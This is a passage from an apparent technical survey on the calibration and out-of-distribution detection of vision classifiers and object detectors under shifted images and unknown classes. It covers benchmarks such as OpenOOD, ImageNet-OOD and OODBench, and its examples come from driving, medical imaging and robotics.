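ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary ImageNet photographs, at five levels of severity. Each corrupted photograph has a clean original with the same label, so any difference in accuracy or confidence between the two comes from the corruption. A tester can also raise the severity step by step and check whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does not keep the severity levels separate. It draws 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity and pools them with other shifted images. The corruptions are also artificial, and blurred test photographs are no longer much of a shift for a network that was trained on blurred photographs.

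The natural-shift sets use images as people took or drew them. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and toys, for 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Nobody controls the size of these shifts, and several things change at once. A drawing of a dog differs from a photograph in texture, colour and background, so a rise in ECE on drawings can't be attributed to any one of them. ImageNet-R also needs a baseline with the same 200 classes, since choosing among 200 is easier than choosing among 1,000. The suite by Zhang and colleagues includes such a version of ImageNet.

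ImageNet-A, the set of hard photographs from the last section, needs more careful interpretation because its images were selected for being ones an earlier network got wrong. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 photographs a confidence of 0.80 and gets 800 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but on its 200 mistakes alone, its accuracy is 0 and its confidence is still 0.80, so its ECE is 0.80. The effect is weaker for a classifier that wasn't used for the selection, but it persists wherever the two make the same mistakes. It probably accounts for part of the ECE of 0.509 that Zou and colleagues found for an uncorrected ResNet-152. ImageNet-A is a good source of difficult cases, but ECE on it does not estimate how miscalibrated a classifier would be on images from a camera in use.

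### Unknown classes

House numbers from SVHN are a common test for CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose classes are animals and vehicles. Tian and colleagues point out that SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and style, while CIFAR-100 has different classes in a similar style. A system might therefore flag house numbers only because their style differs. To vary content alone, they divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups of classes, ordered by how close their names are in meaning to those of CIFAR-10. Groups further in meaning from CIFAR-10 were easier to detect.

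Whether an image set is "unknown" depends on what the classifier learned. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) train a classifier on handwritten digits and count SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as shifted because it contains the same digits. A CIFAR-10 classifier, which learned only animals and vehicles, should have zero confidence on those photographs, while the digit classifier's confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does.

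Researchers usually obtain unknown classes in one of two ways. In open-set recognition, they train on some classes of a dataset and test on all of them (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). This keeps the image style constant but leaves fewer classes to learn, so a CIFAR-10 classifier might learn only six of the ten. In out-of-distribution detection, they usually train on a whole dataset and take the unknown images from another one, which often changes the style too.

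*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines both designs in one suite, along with a test for defects in manufactured goods. It divides the unknown sets for its out-of-distribution tests into "near" sets, which resemble the training images, and "far" sets. The 2023 version by Zhang and colleagues added a larger test of about 40 methods. For ImageNet classifiers, its near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group contains plants, textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O.

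ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily define "near" by meaning, so they sorted the sets into near and far by how hard each one was for detectors. The finding that near sets are harder than far ones is therefore true by construction on ImageNet. It is more informative on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they grouped the sets by content.

No method was best on every benchmark. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own softmax confidence and rejects images that score low. With a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 0.760 on near sets and 0.852 on far ones. ASH, which simplifies the network's internal activations before scoring an image, reached 0.782 and 0.957. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, the ranking reversed, with ASH at 0.753 and softmax confidence at 0.880. Vision transformers were no better than ResNets at this task, although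 they were about five percentage points more accurate. Minderer and colleagues had found transformers better calibrated on shifted images, so an advantage on shifted images does not guarantee one on unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was partly because most of the detectors were designed for convolutional networks.

Some supposedly unknown images belong to a class the classifier knows. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one near set because they overlapped with CIFAR-10's classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found "pastry dough" in a popular unknown-class set for ImageNet, which has a class called "dough". The benchmark counts a classifier's confidence in "dough" as a mistake, even though the answer is correct.

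They therefore built a cleaner set from a larger collection gathered from the same source and in the same way as ImageNet. They left out broader categories and subtypes of ImageNet's classes, all living things, and lookalikes such as the viola and the violin. Choosing classes took 20 hours and final checks took 6, leaving 31,807 images in 637 classes. They compared nine detectors, averaging results over 13 convolutional networks. A version of ASH beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O but fell 0.3 points behind it on the new set. No detector led by as much as one point there. Much of the apparent progress on unknown classes may therefore have come from differences in style between collections.

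### Metrics for each kind of image

ECE and the Brier score require the correct answer to be one of the model's classes, so they are valid for familiar and shifted images. For unknown-class images, Ovadia and colleagues report confidence and entropy instead. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability.

If every known-class answer to an unknown-class image counts as wrong, a system without a "none of these" output has an accuracy of 0 in every confidence bin. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on those images therefore equals its mean confidence, and reporting it as mean confidence is clearer than calling it a calibration error.

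Detection papers mostly report AUROC and FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. The meaning of FPR95 depends on which images count as positive, and the two versions of OpenOOD differ on this. In the first version, familiar images are positive, so FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In the 2023 version, unknown images are positive, so FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of the unknown ones. Switching which images are positive can change FPR95 considerably, but it leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the direction of the score is also reversed.

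Two detectors can have the same AUROC and very different confidence levels. Here is an imaginary pair, each applied to the same four familiar and four unknown images:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on familiar images | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.93 |
| Confidence on unknown images | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
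| Mean confidence on unknown images | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Both detectors score the familiar image higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one familiar and one unknown image. But a rule that rejects every image scoring below 0.5 would reject three of the four unknown images with detector A and none with detector B.

In practice, temperature scaling can similarly change confidence a great deal while hardly affecting detection scores. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet's near sets only from 0.760 to 0.771. In an experiment by Tian and colleagues, the same kind of adjustment cut ECE on familiar images by 80%.

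AUROC is still useful to someone who can choose a threshold on realistic data, because then only the order of the confidence scores matters. Schneider and colleagues prove that error-detection scores, which measure how well uncertainty identifies wrong answers, have the same flaw as ECE. In yes-or-no decisions, no weighting of the possible losses makes either kind of score rank systems by the value of their decisions.

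### Whether to reject a blurred cat

Benchmarks also differ in how they expect a model to respond to shifted images. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tests whether a model called CovariateFlow can flag corrupted ImageNet photographs as out-of-distribution. Under one scoring method, its AUROC averaged 0.78 for fog and 0.58 for changes in brightness. To score perfectly, the model would have to flag every foggy photograph, including those that a classifier labels correctly. Tack and colleagues take the same approach in training by treating rotated copies of the training images as out-of-distribution.

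Yang, Zhou and Liu object that this contradicts a basic aim of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data. In their view, a detector should accept a blurred cat and reject only images of unknown classes. A third approach, called failure detection, ignores where an image came from and asks only whether the classifier gets it right. The approaches lead to different targets:

| Task | Blurred cat, answer "cat" | Blurred cat, answer "dog" | Screwdriver |
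|---|---|---|---|
| Detect any change | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Detect new classes | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Detect failures | Accept | Reject | Reject |

An engineer who wants to know whether a lens is dirty needs to detect any change, and a biologist looking for new species needs to detect new classes. Of these tasks, failure detection is closest to calibration, because its target depends on whether the answer is right. But it requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones, so a system can do it perfectly even if its confidence is badly miscalibrated.

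The choice of task can change which detector looks better. In the ImageNet-OOD tests, Yang and colleagues compared softmax confidence with a detector that uses the largest logit. The largest-logit detector was 0.7 points better at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. Both methods scored unknown images almost identically. The largest-logit detector's advantage came from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had misclassified, which helps when the aim is to accept all familiar images but hurts when the aim is to catch mistakes.

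### What full-spectrum tests found

In a full-spectrum test, the detector has to accept both familiar and shifted images and reject only unknown classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu built three such tests, on digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays. In the X-ray test, the detector trains on images from one source, with and without COVID-19, and images from two other sources count as shifted. Bone X-rays and CT scans serve as unknown classes similar to the familiar ones. Both shifted sets contain only COVID-positive images, so a system that always answered "positive" would get them all right. The sets can still show whether a detector accepts X-rays from other sources, but they are a weak test of diagnosis or calibration.

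On the digits test, a widely used logit-based detector could not separate the known digits from the unknown images. Yang, Zhou and Liu propose a score that estimates how common an image's features are and divides this by how common its style is, so that an unusual style alone should not cause an image to be rejected. They report that it clearly outperformed existing detectors on all three tests.

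Zhang and colleagues ran the test at a larger scale and added images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to those a detector should accept. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near sets. The table gives results for softmax confidence and two other detectors: GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class.

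| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop on the near sets, from 0.729 to 0.662. Training on artificially varied images also helped, and the best near result, 0.697, came from combining SHE with AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each image. These results are from 2023, so newer detectors may do better.

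In the harder ImageNet-OOD tests, all nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, when they had to accept ImageNet-R images and reject photographs of unknown objects. Softmax confidence did best, at 0.480. The pattern was the same with ImageNet-Sketch, where the detectors were more likely to reject a drawing of a known object than a photograph of an unknown one.

Small changes to a familiar image could make a detector rate it as less familiar. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a classifier had identified correctly, and the classifier gave the same answer, still with 98% confidence. A detector called ViM had rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the unknown-class images, but it rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

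They also applied detectors to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and so had no basis for treating any image as familiar. AUROC stayed near 0.5 for unknown classes, as expected. But the detectors flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Some of their response to corruption must therefore come from the network's structure and the image statistics rather than from training.

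For softmax confidence, though, part of the drop in detection performance in full-spectrum tests results from correct behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added the shifted images, the classifier's accuracy on known classes fell from 76% to 54%. Calibrated confidence has to fall with accuracy, so the confidence scores of shifted images move closer to those of unknown ones.

In the notation from the first section, calibrated confidence is $f \times a$, the chance that the image belongs to a known class times the chance that the answer is right if it does. A full-spectrum detector should rank images by $f$ alone, so the two rankings can conflict. Suppose a photograph in thick fog certainly shows an animal from a known class ($f = 1$), but the classifier can identify it only 30% of the time ($a = 0.30$). Its calibrated confidence is 0.30. A clear photograph of a bird might have an $f$ of 0.40,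 because most birds that look like it belong to unknown classes, and an $a$ of 0.95, which gives a calibrated confidence of 0.38. The detector should rank the foggy photograph as more familiar, but the bird should get higher confidence.

A system that has to detect new classes and also give calibrated confidence needs two outputs, because one number cannot do both. The failure-detection results fit this explanation. On ImageNet-R and the unknown objects, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.480 for detecting new classes but 0.761 for detecting failures, the highest of the nine detectors.

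### OODBench and vision-language models

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, and its developers seldom release its training data, so it is hard to be sure that the model has never seen a given class. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining "out-of-distribution" for image-category pairs. It starts with labelled objects in everyday photographs and street scenes. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each category fits the image. A pair counts as out-of-distribution if the true category scores below a threshold or below another category.

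By this definition, a small traffic light beside a large bus can be out-of-distribution, even though traffic lights are common in training data. Lin and colleagues intend this, because they think models learn mainly from the most prominent objects in an image. But the term then covers objects that are merely easy to overlook. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. The hard group has 18,000 that both scoring models picked out, and the simpler group has 22,000 that only one did. Each object appears in two opposite questions, whether the image contains it and whether the image does not contain it, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

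All ten models did worse on the hard group than on ordinary pairs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 92% accuracy to 65%, and a version of Gemini fell from 91% to 64%. LLaVA-NeXT's recall, the share of questions with the answer "yes" that it got right, fell from 84% to 41%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard group to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78%. Newer models probably score higher, so the benchmark's design is of more lasting interest than these numbers.

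As with ImageNet-A, choosing items that one model handles poorly may exaggerate the difficulty for similar models. This could affect LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP's image encoder. When Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The selection therefore does not seem to depend much on CLIP in particular, although LLaVA-NeXT was not among the four.

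Every OODBench question has a correct yes-or-no answer, so its images are at most shifted inputs. ECE and the Brier score would be valid here, but the main results report accuracy and related measures. These show that models overlook more of the objects in these images, but not whether their confidence falls when they do. A test of unknown content would need questions for which none of the permitted answers is correct.

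### When a new question set counts as out-of-distribution

Research on confidence rewards for language and vision-language models often uses "out-of-distribution" in another sense, for test questions that come from a different collection than the training questions. For instance, a vision-language model might train on questions about charts and then be tested on questions about geometry diagrams. The diagrams may be as familiar to the model as the charts, since it could have seen many of both in its earlier training.

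Good calibration on the new collection suggests that the model did not just memorize which confidence to give to one type of question. But it doesn't show that the model's confidence would fall on a blurred chart, let alone approach zero when none of the allowed answers is correct.

A low ECE on new questions can be a coincidence. Like the classifier that always answers "cat", a model that has learned to state a confidence of 0.70 every time will have an ECE of 0 on the new questions if it happens to get 70% of them right. If it got 40% right, its ECE would be 0.30. A low ECE on a second question set therefore means little without the accuracy on both sets and a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

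### What a report on both cases needs

To show that a method gives good confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an evaluation should report results for each group separately, because pooled ECE can hide overconfidence on one group and underconfidence on the other. For familiar and shifted images, it should report accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, with the shifted results divided by type and severity of shift where possible. For images of unknown classes, it should report the mean confidence in the known-class answers and a detection score such as AUROC. It should also state whether the detector was supposed to accept or reject shifted images, since the same AUROC can be good under one rule and bad under the other.

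The proportions of known and unknown images matter when a system accepts some images and rejects others. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of known-class images and 40% of unknown ones. If half of all images are unknown, they make up about 30% of what the system accepts. If only one image in twenty is unknown, they make up about 2%. AUROC is the same in both cases, so it does not show how often an accepted image belongs to an unknown class.

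Finally, researchers should not tune a method on the shift that the test measures. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier studies chose their detectors' settings using the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the unknown classes used for training also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. The 2023 version uses separate unknown classes for training, tuning and testing. Some overlap in style remains, because the ImageNet benchmark takes its tuning images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far test sets.

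Similarity between training and test images can help detection even when the classes differ. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that also trains on ImageNet images of unknown classes. It raised AUROC on the near sets, one of which also comes from ImageNet, from 0.803 with an ordinary network's softmax confidence to 0.883. On the far sets, which look quite different from the extra images, AUROC rose less, from 0.778 to 0.814, and several methods that used no extra images did better.

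## Confidence in driving, medical and robot vision

A deployed system often compares its confidence with a threshold, then either acts or hands the case to a person. The consequences of each choice determine where to set the threshold and how much an error in confidence matters.

### The confidence needed to act

Suppose a right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs $L$, and handing over costs $a$. (In earlier sections $a$ stood for accuracy; here it is a cost.) If the confidence $c$ is calibrated, acting has an expected cost of $(1-c)L$. Acting is therefore cheaper than handing over when

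$$(1-c)L < a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > 1-\frac{a}{L}.$$

If a wrong action is 50 times as bad as a handover, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.98. The handover loss $a$ should include the mistakes of whoever takes over. If that person gets 1% of cases wrong, with the same loss $L$ per mistake, $a$ rises by 50% and the threshold drops to 0.97.

This close to 1, an error of 0.05 in confidence easily changes the decision. With the threshold at 0.98:

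| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.99 | Act | 3a | a |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | Hand over | a | 0.5a |

In this example, overconfidence adds $2a$ to the expected loss and underconfidence adds $0.5a$. In general, a needless handover adds at most $a$, while acting on a worthless answer adds up to $L-a$, which is $49a$ here. Underconfidence can still ruin a system. If every confidence were 0.05 too low, none would exceed 0.95 and the system would hand over everything.

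A system with an ECE of 0.05 could be either dangerous or useless for this decision, even though that score would have looked respectable in most of the tests so far. A reliability diagram with a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 wouldn't help much either, because the decision depends on how the system behaves when its confidence is above 0.98.

Unknown-class images leave even less margin for error. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the known-class images it accepts. If unknown-class images make up just over 1% of everything it accepts, its overall accuracy on accepted images falls below 98%, and handing them all over would have been better.

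### When low confidence is the dangerous error

In the handover rule, low confidence leads to caution, but an object detector in a car usually ignores detections with low confidence. It draws boxes around possible cars and pedestrians, gives each box a confidence, and discards the ones that score too low without anyone reviewing them.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the threshold for this case. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and let $p$ be the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The detector should therefore keep the box when

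$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. To estimate $p$, Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model on the outputs of an existing detector, YOLOv8x, using dashboard-camera images from the BDD100K collection. On other BDD100K images, the model's expected calibration error was only 0.0011. On photographs of real fog from another collection, 17% of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1% threshold contained real objects. Measured in false alarms, the average penalty is 1.7 for dropping one of those boxes and 0.83 for keeping it. The fog made the model underconfident, which leads to missed cars.

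They also tested setting the threshold from a limit on missed objects. Conformal risk control, a general method for setting thresholds, picks the highest threshold at which the miss rate on a calibration set, plus a small correction for the size of the set, stays within the limit. This guarantees that the expected miss rate on new images also stays within the limit, but only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. With a limit of 20%, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Thresholds set on night images brought the misses back under the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

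Changing the score threshold cannot recover an object if the detector proposed no box for it. Even with the minimum score set at 0.001, YOLOv8x missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

### Why detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong, but a detector gives a list of boxes of any length, and a box is rarely exactly right. Researchers compare each box with a true box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 and its class is right. The same box can be correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75, so a detector's calibration figure depends on the matching rule.

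The simplest calibration error for detectors replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that are correct. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, object that this ignores how well the boxes fit. Their localisation-aware error (LaECE) compares the mean confidence $\bar p_j$ in each bin with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes:

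$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar p_j - \text{precision}_j \times \overline{\text{IoU}}_j\,\bigr|$$

They compute this for each class and average the results. If 80% of a detector's boxes are correct, the target confidence is 0.72 when the correct boxes have a mean IoU of 0.9, and 0.48 when their mean IoU is 0.6.

This rewards tight boxes, but confidence no longer means the probability that the object is there. Suppose 95% of a group of boxes contain a real pedestrian, with a mean IoU of 0.6. The target confidence is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, although a driver deciding whether to brake would want to know the 0.95. The thresholds derived above apply to the probability that the object is there, so a detector calibrated for LaECE would have to output that probability separately.

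Boxes that match no object can also lower the measured calibration error. Detectors often keep the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, while images in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, contain about seven objects. Suppose ten boxes have an average gap of 0.20 between confidence and precision, and the detector adds 90 boxes that have zero confidence and match nothing. Those 90 have no gap, so the average falls to 0.02. Oksuz and colleagues showed this effect by adding such boxes to the output of real detectors. They recommend discarding low-scoring boxes before measuring calibration.

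Discarding boxes leaves the opposite problem, because the calibration error excludes missed objects, which have no box and therefore no confidence. A detector could therefore be almost perfectly calibrated even if it reported only the one car in ten that it detected with high confidence.

Even ensembles, the best method in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, are harder to use for object detection. Averaging the answers of several classifiers is easy, but several detectors produce different lists of boxes, and merging them requires deciding which boxes refer to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble of six 3D detectors. In crowded street scenes, the merging step grouped neighbouring traffic cones and barriers together. Average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.38 to 0.33, and the calibration error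 was slightly worse than that of a single uncorrected detector.

### Self-aware object detectors

Oksuz and colleagues also proposed a test protocol that treats the different kinds of image separately. The detector must accept or reject each image as a whole and give calibrated confidences for the boxes in the images it accepts.

| Test images | Number | Required decision |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object types, from a new collection | 45,000 | Accept |
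| The same images, corrupted at severity 1 or 3 | 90,000 | Accept |
| The same images, corrupted at severity 5 | 45,000 | Either |
| No familiar objects | 110,000 | Reject |

Leaving open how to treat the worst corruptions is a sensible answer to the dispute over whether to reject a blurred cat, because at severity 5 the cat may no longer be recognisable. Even the "familiar" images differ slightly from the training images. In the driving version, for example, the detectors train on street scenes from nuImages and are tested on street scenes from BDD100K.

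Oksuz and colleagues scored each image by averaging the uncertainty of its three most confident boxes. With Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, this score separated familiar images from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on everyday scenes and 0.97 on driving scenes. On everyday scenes, the AUROC was 0.998 for house numbers but only 0.84 for unknown objects from the same source as the familiar images. They suggest that detectors do well here because they see perhaps a thousand times as many background patches as objects during training. This trains them constantly in labelling patches as containing no object, which ordinary classifiers are never trained to do.

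The researchers had no unknown images for tuning the rejection threshold, so they made some by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. For the boxes, they fitted a simple linear calibrator on familiar data. The results include the LRP error, which combines missed objects, false boxes and poor overlap, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1.

| Detector and scenes | LaECE, familiar | LaECE, corrupted | LRP error, familiar | LRP error, corrupted |
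|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, everyday | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Deformable DETR, everyday | 0.164 | 0.179 | 0.723 | 0.819 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.731 | 0.830 |
| ATSS, driving | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.715 | 0.815 |

Corruption hardly changed the calibration error, and on driving scenes the error fell. These results look much better than the classifier results in earlier sections, probably partly because LaECE ignores missed objects. When fog hides a car, the detector's score for it drops below the threshold and its box disappears, leaving only the easy boxes. The LRP error, which does count misses, rose by about 0.10 in every row. According to figures that Taylor and colleagues collected, the Faster R-CNN driving detector missed 58% of objects even on the uncorrupted images, while only 13% of the boxes it kept were wrong.

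Benchmark scores can leave out unknown objects in the same way. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examined a common test of whether detectors recognise unknown objects, and found that in one of its image sets the detector drew no box above the threshold in up to 59% of the images. The usual AUROC doesn't count objects that the detector missed, so it would not penalise a car that drove on because it failed to detect an unknown object.

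Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, point out that a detector can find nothing on either a clear, empty road or a busy road in thick fog, so an image without detections isn't necessarily a safe scene. They trained a separate monitor that estimates image quality from the detector's internal features, not its predicted boxes. On COCO images, the monitor separated corrupted from clean images with an AUROC of 0.89 for the mildest corruptions and 0.97 for the most severe. The best score based on a detector's confidence achieved 0.53 and 0.78. The monitor was less dependable in real bad weather, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.97 depending on the dataset, the weather and the training.

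The monitor solves a different problem from calibration, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. A detector may handle a slightly noisy image well but fail on a clean one.

### Using feature density in 3D detection

Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to make the calibrator respond to unfamiliar scenes. They used two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, one with six cameras and the other with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each detector starts from 900 learned vectors, called queries. The network refines each query into a description of one possible object, and later layers use that description to predict the object's class, position and size.

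The method measures how much each refined query resembles those of real objects in the training data. After training, Beemelmanns and colleagues collected the queries that had matched real objects and fitted a density model to them, which gives high values to common kinds of query and low values to rare ones. In use, the system computes the log-density of each new query, rescales it, and expresses it as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average on the calibration set. In the version based on temperature scaling, the temperature becomes

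$$T(z) = T\,\bigl(1+\gamma \tanh(s z)\bigr).$$

The calibration set determines $T$ and $s$. If $s$ is negative, unfamiliar queries get a higher temperature. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the temperature stays between $(1-\gamma)T$ and $(1+\gamma)T$, however unfamiliar the query. This prevents extreme corrections but also limits how much the temperature can adjust to a severe shift.

Another weakness of temperature scaling is that a higher temperature raises any confidence below 0.5, because these detectors give each class its own yes-or-no probability. For example, doubling the temperature raises a confidence of 0.12 to 0.27. Platt scaling avoids this by adding an offset, which lets it lower all the confidences together. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a formula. To include density, Beemelmanns and colleagues apply isotonic regression to a weighted sum of the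 confidence and $z$.

They trained on nuScenes, a collection of street scenes, and used 40% of its validation set for calibration and the rest for the familiar test. For one shifted test, they applied ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption at three severities. For another, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on images from Boston and tested it on images from Singapore. The table gives the precision-based calibration error, with a separate calibrator for each class.

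| Calibrator | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Camera, Singapore | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.101 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| Temperature | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.134 |
| Temperature with density | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.130 |
| Isotonic | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Isotonic with density | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.069 |

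Adding density to the calibrators reduced the error in every shifted test, though often only slightly. With isotonic regression, it cut the error by almost 30% in Singapore but by only about 3% on corrupted scenes. Switching from temperature scaling to isotonic regression helped far more than adding density to either. Even with the best calibrator, the error on corrupted scenes was more than twice as high as on familiar scenes for the camera detector, and almost four times as high for the lidar detector.

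Adding density helped more when a single calibrator served all ten classes. In that setup, it reduced the error of isotonic calibration on corrupted lidar scenes from 0.157 to 0.100. Separate calibrators for each class did even better without density, so density may partly help the shared calibrator by providing information about the object's class.

The detectors also estimate the uncertainty in each box's position, and density improved these estimates too. For the lidar detector on corrupted scenes, the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of the position intervals fell from 0.053 to 0.040. None of the tests included unknown objects, and the results again exclude missed objects.

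### A new scanner or another country

Doctors often use a probability to rule a disease in or out, so its value matters as well as how it ranks patients. Suppose a clinic sends patients home when their estimated risk is below 5%. If a new ultrasound machine caused a classifier to halve every probability, AUROC would not change, but a patient with a true risk of 8% would get an estimate of 4% and be sent home. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) argues for checking calibration separately, since calibration may deteriorate after a shift even when the ranking of patients remains useful.

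The obvious remedy is to adjust the threshold for the new machine, but labelled scans from that machine may not exist yet. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested what can go wrong without them, using classifiers that identify dividing cells in tissue images and test images from a scanner absent from their training. One label-free adjustment sets the new threshold so that the classifier marks the same share of cells as positive as on the old scanners. The table gives F1, which combines precision with the share of dividing cells found, for a small network trained to imitate a large pathology model.

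| Share of cells that are dividing | Old cutoff | Adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| 0.2 | 0.609 | 0.566 |
| 0.6 | 0.784 | 0.770 |

The adjustment helped on the cells as collected, but it hurt when the researchers resampled them so that dividing cells were rarer or more common than on the old scanners, where they made up 32% to 45% of the total. For example, if the classifier must mark 40% of cells as positive and only 20% are dividing, at least half of its positives are wrong. A second network showed the same pattern. Without labels, a change in the scores could come from the scanner or from the patients, and each needs a different correction.

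Referring patients to a doctor is another safeguard, provided that the system is most uncertain about the patients it is likely to misdiagnose. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) tested this by training models to detect diabetic eye disease in American photographs and then evaluating them on Indian ones. The benchmark refers the half of patients, or the 70%, whose diagnoses are most uncertain, and measures accuracy on the rest. Suppose two models each make 10 mistakes on 100 patients, and each refers 50 of them. If the first model's uncertainty is no better than chance, referral removes about 5 mistakes, and accuracy on the remaining patients stays at about 90%. If the second model's referrals include 9 of its mistakes, accuracy on the remaining patients rises to 98%. The standard curve of sensitivity against specificity can't distinguish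 these two models, so a model may look reliable in the new country even when its referrals work poorly there.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a follow-up from July 2026, found such a failure after adapting RETFound, a large pretrained model for retinal images. One version, trained on the Indian photographs, used SNGP, a final layer designed to be less certain about inputs far from the training data. On DDR, a Chinese collection, this version was poorly calibrated, and its uncertainty did not reliably flag the patients whose disease it had missed, whom referral is supposed to protect.

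The study also compares referring uncertain cases to doctors with simply lowering the model's threshold, a comparison that many papers on medical uncertainty would benefit from. Any model can avoid missing disease if its threshold is low enough, so a result of no missed patients is weak evidence for an uncertainty method. The more important measures are how many healthy patients the system wrongly flags and how many cases doctors have to review. On the Indian photographs, referring uncertain cases led to far fewer healthy patients being wrongly flagged than a low threshold did. Referral still had some value on DDR for a different, Bayesian model.

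### Robots that can decline to act

A robot's confidence concerns a whole task, such as putting a bottle in a basket, which takes many actions. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore measure calibration against whether the robot completes the task. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output movements, often as a series of discrete tokens. Zollo and Zemel compute a simple confidence estimate by averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens, usually before the robot has moved.

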